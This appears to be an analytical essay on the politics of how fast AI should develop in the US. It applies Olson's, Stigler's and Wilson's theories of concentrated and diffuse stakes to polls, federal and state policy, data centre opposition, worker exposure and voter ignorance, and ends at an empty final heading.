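# Concentrated benefits and diffuse risks in the politics of AI development speed

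## The question and the ideas it rests on

Most Americans and the federal government disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) should develop. In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Two months later, President Donald Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that his government opposes anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

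A common explanation for the gap starts from how unevenly the stakes fall. It runs as follows.

1. The gains from faster AI are concentrated: a large part goes to a small number of firms and investors, each with a great deal to win.
2. The risks are diffuse: they fall on a very large number of people, few of whom can do much about them alone.
3. People and firms with concentrated stakes organise to influence government. People with diffuse stakes mostly do not.
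4. Policy follows the organised.
5. So policy lets AI develop faster than the majority wants.

Any of the first four claims could be false, in general or for AI, and the following sections test them in turn. The reasoning dates back at least to 1965, when the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups organise more easily than large ones. George Stigler applied a similar logic to regulation in 1971. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a paper on AI policy, restates Stigler's point that firms with concentrated stakes have stronger reasons to influence rule-making than scattered consumers do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies it to technology law, where a regulated company has a very large stake in a new statute and each voter has a small one, even if the voters' combined stake is large. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between policymakers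 and an industry that is turning into an interest group as it grows.

Stigler's theory is that firms get the rules they want, but those need not be the rules that allow the most speed. An established developer might welcome costly audits that a smaller rival cannot afford. Some AI company leaders have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The claim that policy follows organised interests therefore supports the conclusion that policy is too fast for the majority only if those interests, on balance, want speed.

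### The decisions that set the pace

Pace policy here means any government decision that speeds up or slows down AI development, including a decision to leave it alone. Some of these decisions apply directly to developers. A limit on training would cap or halt the large computing runs that produce new models. The best-known proposal is a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Licensing would require developers to get permission first. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Congress has enacted neither a training limit nor a licensing requirement.

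Audits are a milder measure, since they add cost and delay without forbidding anything. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would require independent audits, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, but this threshold does not limit how much computing they may use.

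Liability rules affect the pace of AI development because a firm that must pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to test them for longer. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to reduce developers' liability. Its legislative framework would stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, as National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) explains. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has since published a roadmap that calls for AI liability rules.

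Government also controls some of the physical inputs, because the data centres where firms train and run models need permits. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill, which has not become law, to pause construction of new data centres, while the Trump administration issued an executive order to ease federal permitting (NDTV, *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?*, 2026).

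Export controls restrict who may buy or use advanced chips abroad. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls with an interim rule against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These controls slow AI development in China, but their effect on the pace of American development is less clear. They reduce American chipmakers' sales, but they may leave more chips for American buyers, and a larger American lead weakens the argument that slowing down at home would let China win the AI race.

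Pre-emption is when a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Whether it speeds up AI development depends on the rule's wording. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling, barring states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, proposed turning the ceiling into a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive and weaker ones would be overridden. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes both versions.

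### Why leaving AI alone is a decision

A government that does nothing about AI still has a policy on the pace of development, because existing law applies by default. In the United States, firms may generally build anything the law doesn't forbid. No federal statute gives an agency broad power over the development or use of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, December 2026) still described states as acting in the absence of a comprehensive federal law. A developer therefore needs money, chips and electricity to train a larger model, but no federal licence, and competition among firms sets the pace.

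Slowing AI development therefore normally requires a new law, while continuing at the current speed does not. A bill must get through committees, both chambers of Congress and usually a 60-vote threshold in the Senate, and then the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override his veto. Opponents need to win at only one of these points. Political scientists call this status quo bias, the tendency of a political system to keep existing policy even when many people want change. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities elected in the November 2026 midterms at no fewer than 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. An override takes 290 and 67 votes when every member votes, so even if every Democrat supported a law to slow AI, it would need Trump's signature or a good many Republican votes.

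The Commerce Department, however, tightened its chip rule under powers it already had. States can also legislate on their own, although the White House has pressured them. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader in February 2026 to oppose a bill on advanced AI as "unfixable", and that the bill died in the Senate.

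Status quo bias also works against the industry when the industry asks for change. Only Congress, not an executive order, can pre-empt state laws outright (Roll Call, *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard*, 2026). In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Inertia helps those who want speed in debates over training, but it has so far helped those who want rules in debates over state powers.

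### The pace a majority would choose

The claim that policy is faster than the majority wants requires an account of what the majority wants when people disagree. The usual account is the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black derived in 1948. Suppose that pace is a scale from 0 (development halts) to 10 (no restraint), and that five voters have ideal paces of 2, 3, 4, 7 and 10. The median voter, the one in the middle, wants 4. In a vote between 4 and any faster pace, the voters at 2, 3 and 4 will back 4. In a vote between 4 and any slower pace, the voters at 4, 7 and 10 will back it. So 4 beats every alternative by at least three votes to two, which makes it the majority-rule outcome.

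If actual policy stands at 7 and a pollster asks these five people about it, three say "too fast", one says "about right" and one says "too slow". That is roughly the pattern in the AP-NORC poll, except that a smaller share of the poll's respondents said "too slow". But voters with ideals of 5, 6, 6.5, 7 and 10 would give the same answers, and their median is 6.5, barely below current policy. A question about direction shows which side of current policy the median voter is on, but not how far away that voter is.

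The theorem holds if the choice lies along a single dimension and preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has one ideal point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Real policy on the pace of AI development doesn't fit the first condition well, since a voter may want tight controls on chips and easy permits for data centres. With two or more dimensions, majority rule usually has no stable winner.

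Arguments about a race with China can break that second condition. Suppose three voters must choose between a halt, a moderate slowdown and full speed. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers the slowdown, then full speed, then the halt. The third prefers full speed, then the halt, and likes the slowdown least, believing it would give up the lead without removing the danger. Two of the three prefer a halt to the slowdown, two prefer the slowdown to full speed, and two prefer full speed to a halt. Each option therefore loses to one of the others, and whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the result. If many Americans thought like the third voter, there might be no single pace that the majority wants.

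Even where both conditions hold, the theorem identifies the pace that would win a straight vote on pace. Americans instead choose between candidates who differ on many other issues, and AI may weigh little in their choice. The law can therefore differ from what the median voter wants, and the argument about organised interests is a claim about what shapes the law when it does.

### The pace that would be best

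Majority rule does not necessarily produce the best policy. One standard for "best" is the utilitarian optimum, the policy that maximizes the sum of everyone's welfare. Majority rule can miss this optimum because each vote counts equally, however much the voter stands to gain or lose (their preference intensity).

The same five voters illustrate the difference. In this example, each voter is right about which pace would serve them best and loses welfare for every step between that pace and the actual one. The table adds up the losses, first with equal stakes of one unit per step and then with one voter losing three units per step.

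| Pace chosen | Total loss, equal stakes | Total loss, voter at 10 has triple stakes | Total loss, voter at 2 has triple stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 15 |
| 4 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| 7 | 15 | 21 | 25 |
| 10 | 24 | 24 | 40 |

When all voters have equal stakes, the loss is smallest at 4, which is also where the majority would put policy. If the voter who wants maximum speed has triple stakes, the optimum moves to 7. If the most cautious voter has triple stakes, it moves to 3. The vote comes out at 4 in all three cases, because ballots don't record that one person cares three times as much as another.

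The optimum also depends on how harm grows with distance from a person's ideal. If it grows with the square of the distance and everyone has equal stakes, the optimum is the average of the five ideals, 5.2, and the majority can miss it even though nobody cares more than anybody else.

Under this standard, small stakes spread over many people count in full. If one firm gains 1,000 units from a faster pace and a million people each lose a hundredth of a unit, the million lose 10,000 between them and the faster pace is worse, even though hardly any of them would complain. If the firm instead gained 10,000 and the million lost 1,000 between them, the faster pace would be better. A concentrated benefit can therefore come with a positive or a negative total. The optimal pace also depends on what would actually happen at each speed, which voters, firms and presidents may all misjudge.

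Three questions need separate answers: what the majority wants, what policy does, and what would be best. Opinion research helps answer the first, and the record of laws, orders and vetoes helps answer the second. Neither can settle the third, which requires forecasts of AI's effects and a view about whose welfare counts. People easily confuse these questions, for example by treating a poll showing that most people think AI is moving too fast as proof that it should slow down, or a lobbying budget as proof that the resulting policy is bad.

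Knowing that a policy departs from what the majority wants also isn't enough to identify the cause. Suppose the government holds the pace at 7 when the median voter wants 4. Firms may have paid for that, or the president may sincerely believe that slowing down would give China an advantage, which is the reason the Los Angeles Times reports for Trump's resistance. The pace is three steps from the median voter's choice in both cases, and each of the five voters has the same loss in both cases.

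## Who gains from faster AI and who bears the risk

The argument that organised firms keep AI policy more favourable to speed than most people want begins with the claims that a few firms and investors get much of the gain from faster development and that the risks are spread thinly across everyone.

The concentration of a gain or loss depends on the share of the total that falls on each member of the group. If one of six firms takes half of a gain and the others take a tenth each, the gain is highly concentrated. If 260 million people, roughly the adult population of the United States, bear a loss equally, each bears one 260-millionth of it. Economists often summarize such shares with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of their squares. The index is 0.30 for the six firms, the same as if 3.3 equal firms had divided the gain, and one 260-millionth for the adults.

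How concentrated a loss is does not determine its size, certainty or timing. A farmer who loses a $5,000 strip of land to a new road bears the whole loss, while a $26 trillion loss divided equally among 260 million people costs each of them $100,000. A one-in-ten chance of losing $50,000 has the same expected cost as a sure loss of $5,000, whether one person bears it or many. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a loss of $100,000 ten years from now counts as about $61,000 today. A chipmaker's gain from faster AI may arrive with next quarter's orders, while a catastrophe may be decades off or never happen. The diffuse stake in AI therefore differs from the concentrated one in certainty and timing as well as in how many people share it, and any of these differences could explain why the people who hold the diffuse stake do little.

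### Wilson's four types of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson built a theory of politics on this distinction. He thought economists were wrong to explain regulation mainly as capture by the regulated firms, so in the late 1970s he sent students to study how government agencies regulate, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. He set out his alternative in the last chapter of the resulting book, published in 1980. His theory sorts policies into four types by whether their benefits are concentrated or diffuse and whether their costs are concentrated or diffuse. The examples below come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a Stanford teaching page.

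| Type of politics | Benefits | Costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Concentrated | Diffuse | River and harbour projects |
| Entrepreneurial | Diffuse | Concentrated | Closing a tax loophole |
| Interest-group | Concentrated | Concentrated | Telecommunications |
| Majoritarian | Diffuse | Diffuse | Increases in welfare payments |

When the federal government dredges a harbour, the port and its shippers gain a great deal, while taxpayers elsewhere each pay a few cents and rarely notice. Closing a tax loophole does the opposite. The firms that benefit from the loophole will fight to keep it, and each ordinary taxpayer gains too little to fight back, so the change needs a politician, journalist or campaigner who can make the public care. Wilson called these people policy entrepreneurs, and this pattern entrepreneurial politics. Telecommunications rules often move money between large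 companies that all have lobbyists. An increase in welfare payments moves money from a broad group of taxpayers to a broad group of recipients.

The type of politics depends on the proposal. Opening a tax loophole is client politics, while closing it is entrepreneurial politics. Shielding AI developers from liability is client politics because it offers a few firms a large gain at a cost spread over the public. Licensing developers or capping training runs is entrepreneurial politics because it would impose large costs on those firms to reduce a risk spread over the public. Chip exports look more like interest-group politics, since Nvidia gains from selling to China while American AI developers have reasons to want those chips kept from their Chinese rivals.

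*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter for a Princeton course, raises a serious objection to Wilson's scheme. It argues that politics determines who pays for a policy, so the spread of costs and benefits can't be treated as an independent cause of the politics. The chapter instead sorts issues by which sides are organised. In Texas, for example, regulators proposed a standard contract in November 2026 under which data centres and other large users would pay the full cost of the facilities that connect them to the grid, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Under a different contract, other customers could pay part of the bill, so the same equipment can produce either a concentrated or a diffuse cost.

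The objection is right about costs that a regulator can reassign, but much of what is at stake in AI can't be reassigned, since no contract can transfer the risk of a catastrophe to a few firms. We also can't use the chapter's scheme to work out whether concentrated stakes cause people to organise, because it takes the organising as given.

### How large a diffuse risk can be

It is easy to slide from "diffuse" to "small". An illustrative calculation shows why that is a mistake.

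If faster AI development added one percentage point to each American adult's chance of death, and a life is valued at $10 million, the added risk to each adult would be valued at 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. Across 260 million adults, the total would be $26 trillion.

US agencies put a value of about this size on preventing a death when they judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million. Economists derive such values from the trade-offs people make with small risks. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 in pay for an added 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they accept $10 million for one expected death. A one-percentage-point risk is a hundred times larger, and people usually want compensation to rise faster than the risk. But many people do not have $100,000 to pay to avoid the risk, so the figure expresses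 their potential loss in money rather than what they would pay.

The one percentage point is an assumption, and the result shrinks in proportion to it.

| Added chance of death | Stake per adult | Total for 260 million adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $100,000 | $26 trillion |
| 0.1 points | $10,000 | $2.6 trillion |
| 0.01 points | $1,000 | $260 billion |
| 0.001 points | $100 | $26 billion |

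Nobody has measured how much risk speed adds, and forecasts of the total risk differ widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predicting world events) gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. If faster development raised either risk by a fifth, and if disempowerment counts as death, the researchers' figure would imply one extra percentage point of risk and a total stake of $26 trillion. The superforecasters' figure would imply 0.076 extra points, a stake of $7,600 for each adult and about $2 trillion in total.

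By a rough estimate, the leading AI firms, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, are together worth $8 trillion, less than a third of $26 trillion. Their total would still be below $26 trillion if all three doubled in value. Because valuations change quickly, the estimate uses round numbers. It puts Nvidia at $5 trillion, a value it first reached in October 2025, and assumes $1.5 trillion each for OpenAI and Anthropic.

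Even this comparison overstates the firms' stake, because a slowdown would not wipe out their whole value. If they lost a fifth of it, the loss would be $1.6 trillion. The public's stake would equal that loss if faster development added about 0.06 percentage points of risk, or six chances in 10,000. If the added risk is higher than this, the public has more at stake than these firms, even though each person's share is vastly smaller, and if it is well below this, the firms have more at stake. This doesn't settle whether a slowdown would be a good idea, because other people also gain from faster AI.

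### How much of the benefit goes to the firms

A small number of people have very large stakes in the pace of AI, and their political giving is one sign of this. Scripps News found that Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections), had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz. Not all of the giving is meant to speed up AI. Public First Action, which says it supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI, had raised $80 million, half from Anthropic.

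People with large individual stakes in faster AI may not collect most of the benefit. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus used data on American business from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total social value of their innovations. Customers got nearly all the rest, mostly through lower prices.

William Nordhaus estimates that innovators capture only about 7% of the value of an invention at the start, and that their extra profits then decline by about 20% a year as competitors copy the invention. If an invention saves society $100 every year, the innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. After 15 years the innovator has collected about $34 of the $1,500 saved, a little over 2%.

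If Nordhaus's ratio held for AI, every $1 trillion that innovators gained would come with about $44 trillion for everyone else. Those gains are as diffuse as the risks, going to people who use the models, customers of firms that become more productive, and patients whose treatments arrive sooner. If faster AI lowered each adult's chance of death by one percentage point through better medicine, that benefit would also be worth $100,000 per person and would cancel the risk in the earlier example.

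The ratio may not carry over to AI. It is an average for a whole economy over half a century, and a few firms that control the best models and chips might keep a larger share of the value for longer. Strong competition, including from developers that release their models for anyone to download, would tend to lower their share. Even at ten times Nordhaus's rate, though, innovators would keep 22% of the value and 78% would still go to other people.

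A more important limit is that Nordhaus estimated the value of having an innovation at all, while policy on the speed of AI development mostly affects when it arrives. Suppose an AI system would be worth $1 trillion a year to society. Getting it two years earlier is worth about $2 trillion, however long people go on using it afterwards. A patient who would otherwise have died in those two years gains enormously. Someone born fifty years from now would have the system either way, so they would gain much less from the head start, but they would lose everything if speed led to extinction. Whether speed is worth the risk therefore depends heavily on the moral question of how much to count people who do not yet exist.

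Even the profits are less concentrated than they look, because pension funds and ordinary savers own part of the big technology companies. The richest tenth of American households do own close to 90% of the corporate stock and mutual funds that households hold, according to Federal Reserve data. But that tenth is some 13 million households, and few of them have a stake like a founder's or early investor's.

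The benefits of AI are concentrated only in a narrower sense than the usual argument needs. Firms and their investors have by far the largest individual stakes, but they probably don't receive most of the benefit. If most of the benefits and most of the risks are diffuse, the politics of AI speed look majoritarian, except that a small group on one side has enough at stake to organise. That group's lobbying may also serve the many other people who benefit from speed, while the people who bear the diffuse risk have no group of comparable wealth whose profits depend on caution, though Anthropic's money is a partial exception.

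### Data centres: costs that fall on particular towns

Data centres are the clearest counterexample to the claim that the harms are diffuse. People all over the world can use a model, but those who live near the buildings that run it get the noise, the construction and the demand for water. One project used 29 million gallons of water over 15 months before low water pressure alerted nearby residents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

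Residents have organised against these costs. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks the opposition, counted at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year (*Q1 2026*, 2026). Active opposition groups more than doubled over the same period and spanned 49 states. For the second quarter, Tom's Hardware reports that the project counted $68 billion of investment and 843 groups. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Data centres also became an issue in the midterm elections. From the start of 2026 to the day after those elections, voters decided 47 local measures on data centres and backed tighter controls in 46 of them, according to a Ballotpedia count in *More cities move to ban data centers after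 midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

It is hard to say how much local opposition has slowed data center construction. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites data from Heatmap, an energy news and research company, showing that developers had cancelled at least $260 billion of projects after sustained local opposition. About half of all projects that met a backlash in 2026 were cancelled. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* suggests a much smaller effect. It reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts due by 2027.

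The two findings may both be right, because they measure different things. A town can ban data centres with no project under way, and a developer can abandon a site where there is no ban. Cancelled projects may also reappear in another county. The build-out remains very large in any case, with the largest technology companies expecting to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, according to Random Lengths News.

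Local opposition can fail even when the harms of a project are concentrated in one place. Fortune (2026) reported in May that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre and that construction began weeks later. Some towns also see data centres as a benefit. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium because it would have blocked a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed, according to The News Minute's *New York imposes a one year data center moratorium as concerns grow*. New York's governor imposed a one-year pause on large data centres, but the state had not attracted the largest ones, so it had less to lose than a state that already depends on the industry.

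Texas is a better test because it accounts for 25% to 30% of the American data centre capacity due by 2030, according to an analyst's estimate in CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of data centres and a halt to new grid connections until regulators finished it. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reported that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts of power, more than five times the state's record demand, and that data centres accounted for about 90% of the requests.

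KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that the pause could delay about 300 large data centres but left many others untouched. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) explains that projects may be exempt if they generate all their own power or sit in the roughly 50 counties outside the main Texas grid. Many of the requests were speculative, so the 474 gigawatts greatly overstates what the pause held up. In September Abbott also halted environmental permits, and that halt ended in mid-November. By 28 November there was no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended. Abbott had by then lost his re-election race to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who has promised her own moratorium.

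In his letter, Abbott justified the pause by citing energy costs, grid reliability and water supply. The pause also covers data centres that mine cryptocurrency. This is typical of local fights, where people object to a building and not necessarily to the technology inside it. Their opposition can still slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but the size of the slowdown isn't tied to the risk from AI. A town worried about its wells will object just as strongly to a data centre that streams films. If the developer then builds the same facility in another state, the town avoids the burden but the national pace hardly changes.

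In Wilson's terms, these fights are interest-group politics, with a developer on one side and a town on the other. They are also the part of AI policy where governments have done the most to slow development. This fits the theory that governments listen to groups facing concentrated losses, but it is weak evidence for it, because local governments control land use and can block projects without Congress, while a national campaign for training limits would need Congress to act.

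Some of the cost of data centres is diffuse as well. Studies that Fortune (2026) cited in June put the resulting rise in wholesale electricity costs at 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. If a household pays $1,800 a year for power and half of that reflects wholesale costs, its bill would rise by $54 to $261 a year. For 130 million households, the total is $7 billion to $34 billion a year. That may well exceed what the neighbours lose, but a household in a distant suburb has much less reason to attend a planning meeting than the neighbours do.

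### Workers in exposed occupations

Workers whose jobs AI can do are harder to classify, because there are many of them and some could lose a great deal. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, estimated in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) that about 19% of American workers, some 30 million people, could see language models affect at least half of their tasks. These workers won't necessarily lose out, since a model that does half of someone's tasks may make that person more productive and better paid.

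People who lose their jobs can earn less for years afterward. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost jobs at struggling firms in the early 1980s, and found that years later they still earned about a quarter less than they otherwise would have. For someone on $60,000 a year, a similar loss over ten years would come to $150,000, more than the stake in the catastrophe example. If faster AI did this to one exposed worker in ten, three million people would lose a total of $450 billion. Each would bear one three-millionth of that loss, so it is still diffuse by the strict definition, although it is far more concentrated than a risk that falls on the whole population.

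Early evidence suggests that job losses fall unevenly within occupations exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen relative to that of other workers since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady. Other causes could also explain the timing, such as higher interest rates, which slowed hiring at technology firms at about the same time.

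Smaller and better-defined occupations have already won protection. Hollywood screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and obtained limits on how studios may use AI to write scripts, and dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts secured limits on port automation in their latest contract. Because these agreements bind employers, they affect how fast firms adopt AI, and only indirectly how fast laboratories develop it.

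People who have not yet entered an occupation are in a weaker position. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* gives future victims of gun violence as an example of a group that can't organise because its members don't know they belong to it. Much the same is true of students who would have taken entry-level jobs in 2030 that firms will have stopped offering by then.

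## Why small groups organise and large ones often do not

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that large groups cannot be expected to act on a shared interest, even if every member is rational and they all agree on what the group needs. Many political scientists of the 1950s had built theories of interest groups on the expectation that people with a shared interest would act on it.

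His argument concerns collective goods, which everyone in a group enjoys once they exist, whether or not they helped to provide them. A tariff is a collective good for the firms in the protected industry. A law that slowed AI would be one for everybody who wants a slower pace, including those who did nothing to get it passed. Each of them therefore has a reason to free ride, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to provide it. Olson points out that even national governments, which can appeal to patriotism and provide a police force, can't fund themselves through voluntary gifts and have to collect taxes.

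### How much one member will pay for

Olson's own illustration is a group of property owners who lobby for a tax rebate. Call the size of the rebate T. The group's gain, V_g, is T multiplied by S_g, the total value of the group's property. Member i gets a fraction F_i of that gain, in proportion to the property they own. The lobbying costs C, which rises with T. A member who pays for it alone will push for a larger rebate until the next unit costs as much as it brings them:

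F_i × dV_g/dT = dC/dT

Here dV_g/dT is what one more unit of rebate adds to the group's gain, and dC/dT is what it adds to the cost. The group as a whole does best where dV_g/dT = dC/dT, without the F_i. Since F_i is less than one, the member stops before reaching that point.

That condition determines how much a member would buy if buying any is worthwhile. Lobbying has start-up costs, so the member's total gain must also exceed the total cost, which means F_i must be larger than C/V_g.

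Suppose each unit of rebate is worth $100,000 to the group, and that T units cost a fixed $100,000 plus T² thousand dollars. One owner has 40% of the property and six others have 10% each. The large owner gains $40,000 from each unit and stops at 20 units, paying $500,000 for a gain of $800,000. A small owner acting alone would stop at 5 units and pay $125,000 for a gain of $50,000, so none of them would start. The small owners won't add to the 20 units either, because the next one costs about $40,000 and brings each of them $10,000. The group therefore gets 20 units and a net gain of $1.5 million, while its best outcome would be 50 units and a net gain of $2.4 million.

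The large owner pays the full cost and gets 40% of the benefit, while each small owner gets $200,000 without paying anything. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he intended no moral judgement. He thought it might explain why large countries pay so much of NATO's costs.

The owners can solve this problem by agreeing to split the cost of every additional unit in the same proportions as the benefit. Each of them will then want 50 units. But somebody has to negotiate the agreement, and each owner has a reason to hold out for a smaller share of the cost.

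### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson calls a group privileged if at least one member would gain from providing the good even while paying for all of it. At these costs, an owner needs more than a fifth of the total gain to benefit from paying alone. The seven owners are a privileged group because one of them has 40%, but ten equal owners would not be, since each would have only a tenth.

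The ten might be an intermediate group, in which no member would pay the whole bill but everyone can see who has stopped contributing. If one quits, the others face noticeably larger bills and may quit too, so each may keep paying to avoid this. Olson says such a group may or may not organise.

A latent group has so many members that nobody notices whether any one of them contributes. Such a group doesn't provide itself with the collective good, however valuable, unless something other than the good itself induces members to contribute. Larger groups are also harder to organise.

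Large groups often need a selective incentive to organise, meaning a reward for individuals who contribute or a punishment for those who don't. Taxes and compulsory union membership work by coercion, while the American Medical Association relied heavily on rewards. It helped members defend against malpractice suits and published a journal that 89% of the doctors in a Michigan survey received. Doctors joined for these services, and in Olson's account the association's lobbying power was a by-product.

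Industries seldom need such devices, because they contain few firms. Olson cites an index of registered lobbies from the late 1940s in which 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business, and a list of 421 trade associations in metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. These figures are evidence that business organises easily, but they don't measure how often it wins.

Olson's claim about which groups win is narrower than the popular version. He thought single industries had disproportionate power over matters special to them, such as a tariff or a tax loophole, because they were usually the only organised group involved. Business as a whole is itself a latent group, and he noted that it had failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare legislation. If he was right, AI developers should be strongest on a clause about their own liability and weaker on issues that draw in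 unions, churches, other industries and the national press, as a general slowdown might.

### What a dollar of lobbying returns

The same reasoning applies to policy on the speed of AI development. Suppose that each dollar of lobbying raises the chance of the policy it supports by one in ten billion, a figure invented to keep the sums easy. On one side, five firms would share a gain of $100 billion equally. On the other, 260 million adults each have the $100,000 stake from the earlier illustration of a one-percentage-point risk of death.

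| Who gives the dollar | Stake | Expected return to the giver | Expected return to the giver's whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five firms | $20 billion | $2 | $10 |
| One citizen | $100,000 | a thousandth of a cent | $2,600 |

Only the firm gives, even though a citizen's dollar would benefit citizens as a group 260 times as much as the firm's dollar benefits the firms. If every adult gave one dollar, the chance of the policy they favour would rise by 2.6 percentage points, which is worth $2,600 to each of them. But anyone who kept their dollar would lose only a thousandth of a cent in expected benefit.

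In practice, later dollars probably buy less influence than early ones. A firm acting alone would then stop spending once another dollar shifted the chance by less than one in 20 billion, while the five firms acting together would continue until it shifted the chance by less than one in 100 billion. So the firms also spend less than their shared interest justifies, but they underspend far less than the public does.

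The example assumes that citizens count only their own stake. A citizen who valued a stranger's gain at 1/2,600th of their own would have reason to give, and plenty of people care about strangers more than that. Olson says his theory of large groups doesn't depend on selfishness, since no single gift makes a perceptible difference. This is a weak point in the book, because an effect of one in ten billion is imperceptible but not zero, and in the example it applies to 260 million people. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan made the same argument in 2007 to explain why sensible people vote.

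Altruism doesn't reliably get a latent group to organise, however. A generous citizen has to believe that the lobbying works and that it does more good than giving the dollar to a malaria charity. Another equally generous citizen may think that faster AI will cure diseases, and give to the other side. Olson conceded that his theory offers little insight into charitable and religious lobbies. He also wrote, in a footnote on utopian movements, that a person who expects an infinite benefit could rationally contribute even to a huge group. Someone who regards human extinction as an infinite loss would be in that position, but a finite stake would have to exceed $10 billion in this example.

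### Why voters don't study the question

Voting takes less effort than lobbying, but becoming informed enough to vote well takes time and effort. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs observed that a voter who becomes well informed has no perceptible effect on the result, and so gets much the same government either way. The economics blogger DBx (2017) quotes the passage, in which Downs concludes that the individual "is motivated to shirk his share of the costs". Political scientists call this rational ignorance.

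Rough figures show how little financial reason a voter has to study AI policy. Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. At those odds, if a voter had $100,000 at stake and the two candidates differed completely on AI, a fully informed vote would be worth about a sixth of a cent to that voter. Ten hours of reading about AI policy, at $30 an hour, would cost $300.

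Voters' ignorance helps organised groups in a second way. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, argues that if everybody knew everything, a government seeking votes would give each citizen's preferences equal weight. When voters are unsure, people with money can sway other people's votes by supplying a one-sided selection of true facts, so a government that wants re-election has to give these persuaders extra weight. It also has to give more weight to people with intense views on an issue, because they are more likely to vote on that issue alone.

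Voters do have shortcuts. Arthur Lupia surveyed Californians who voted on five rival insurance measures in 1988 and found that poorly informed voters who knew which side the insurance industry was on voted much like well-informed ones. That shortcut works less well for AI, where developers and their executives have put money behind opposing campaigns. Polls can be lopsided even when voters are rationally ignorant, because a person can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without knowing how their senator voted on pre-emption.

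### Do larger groups really provide less?

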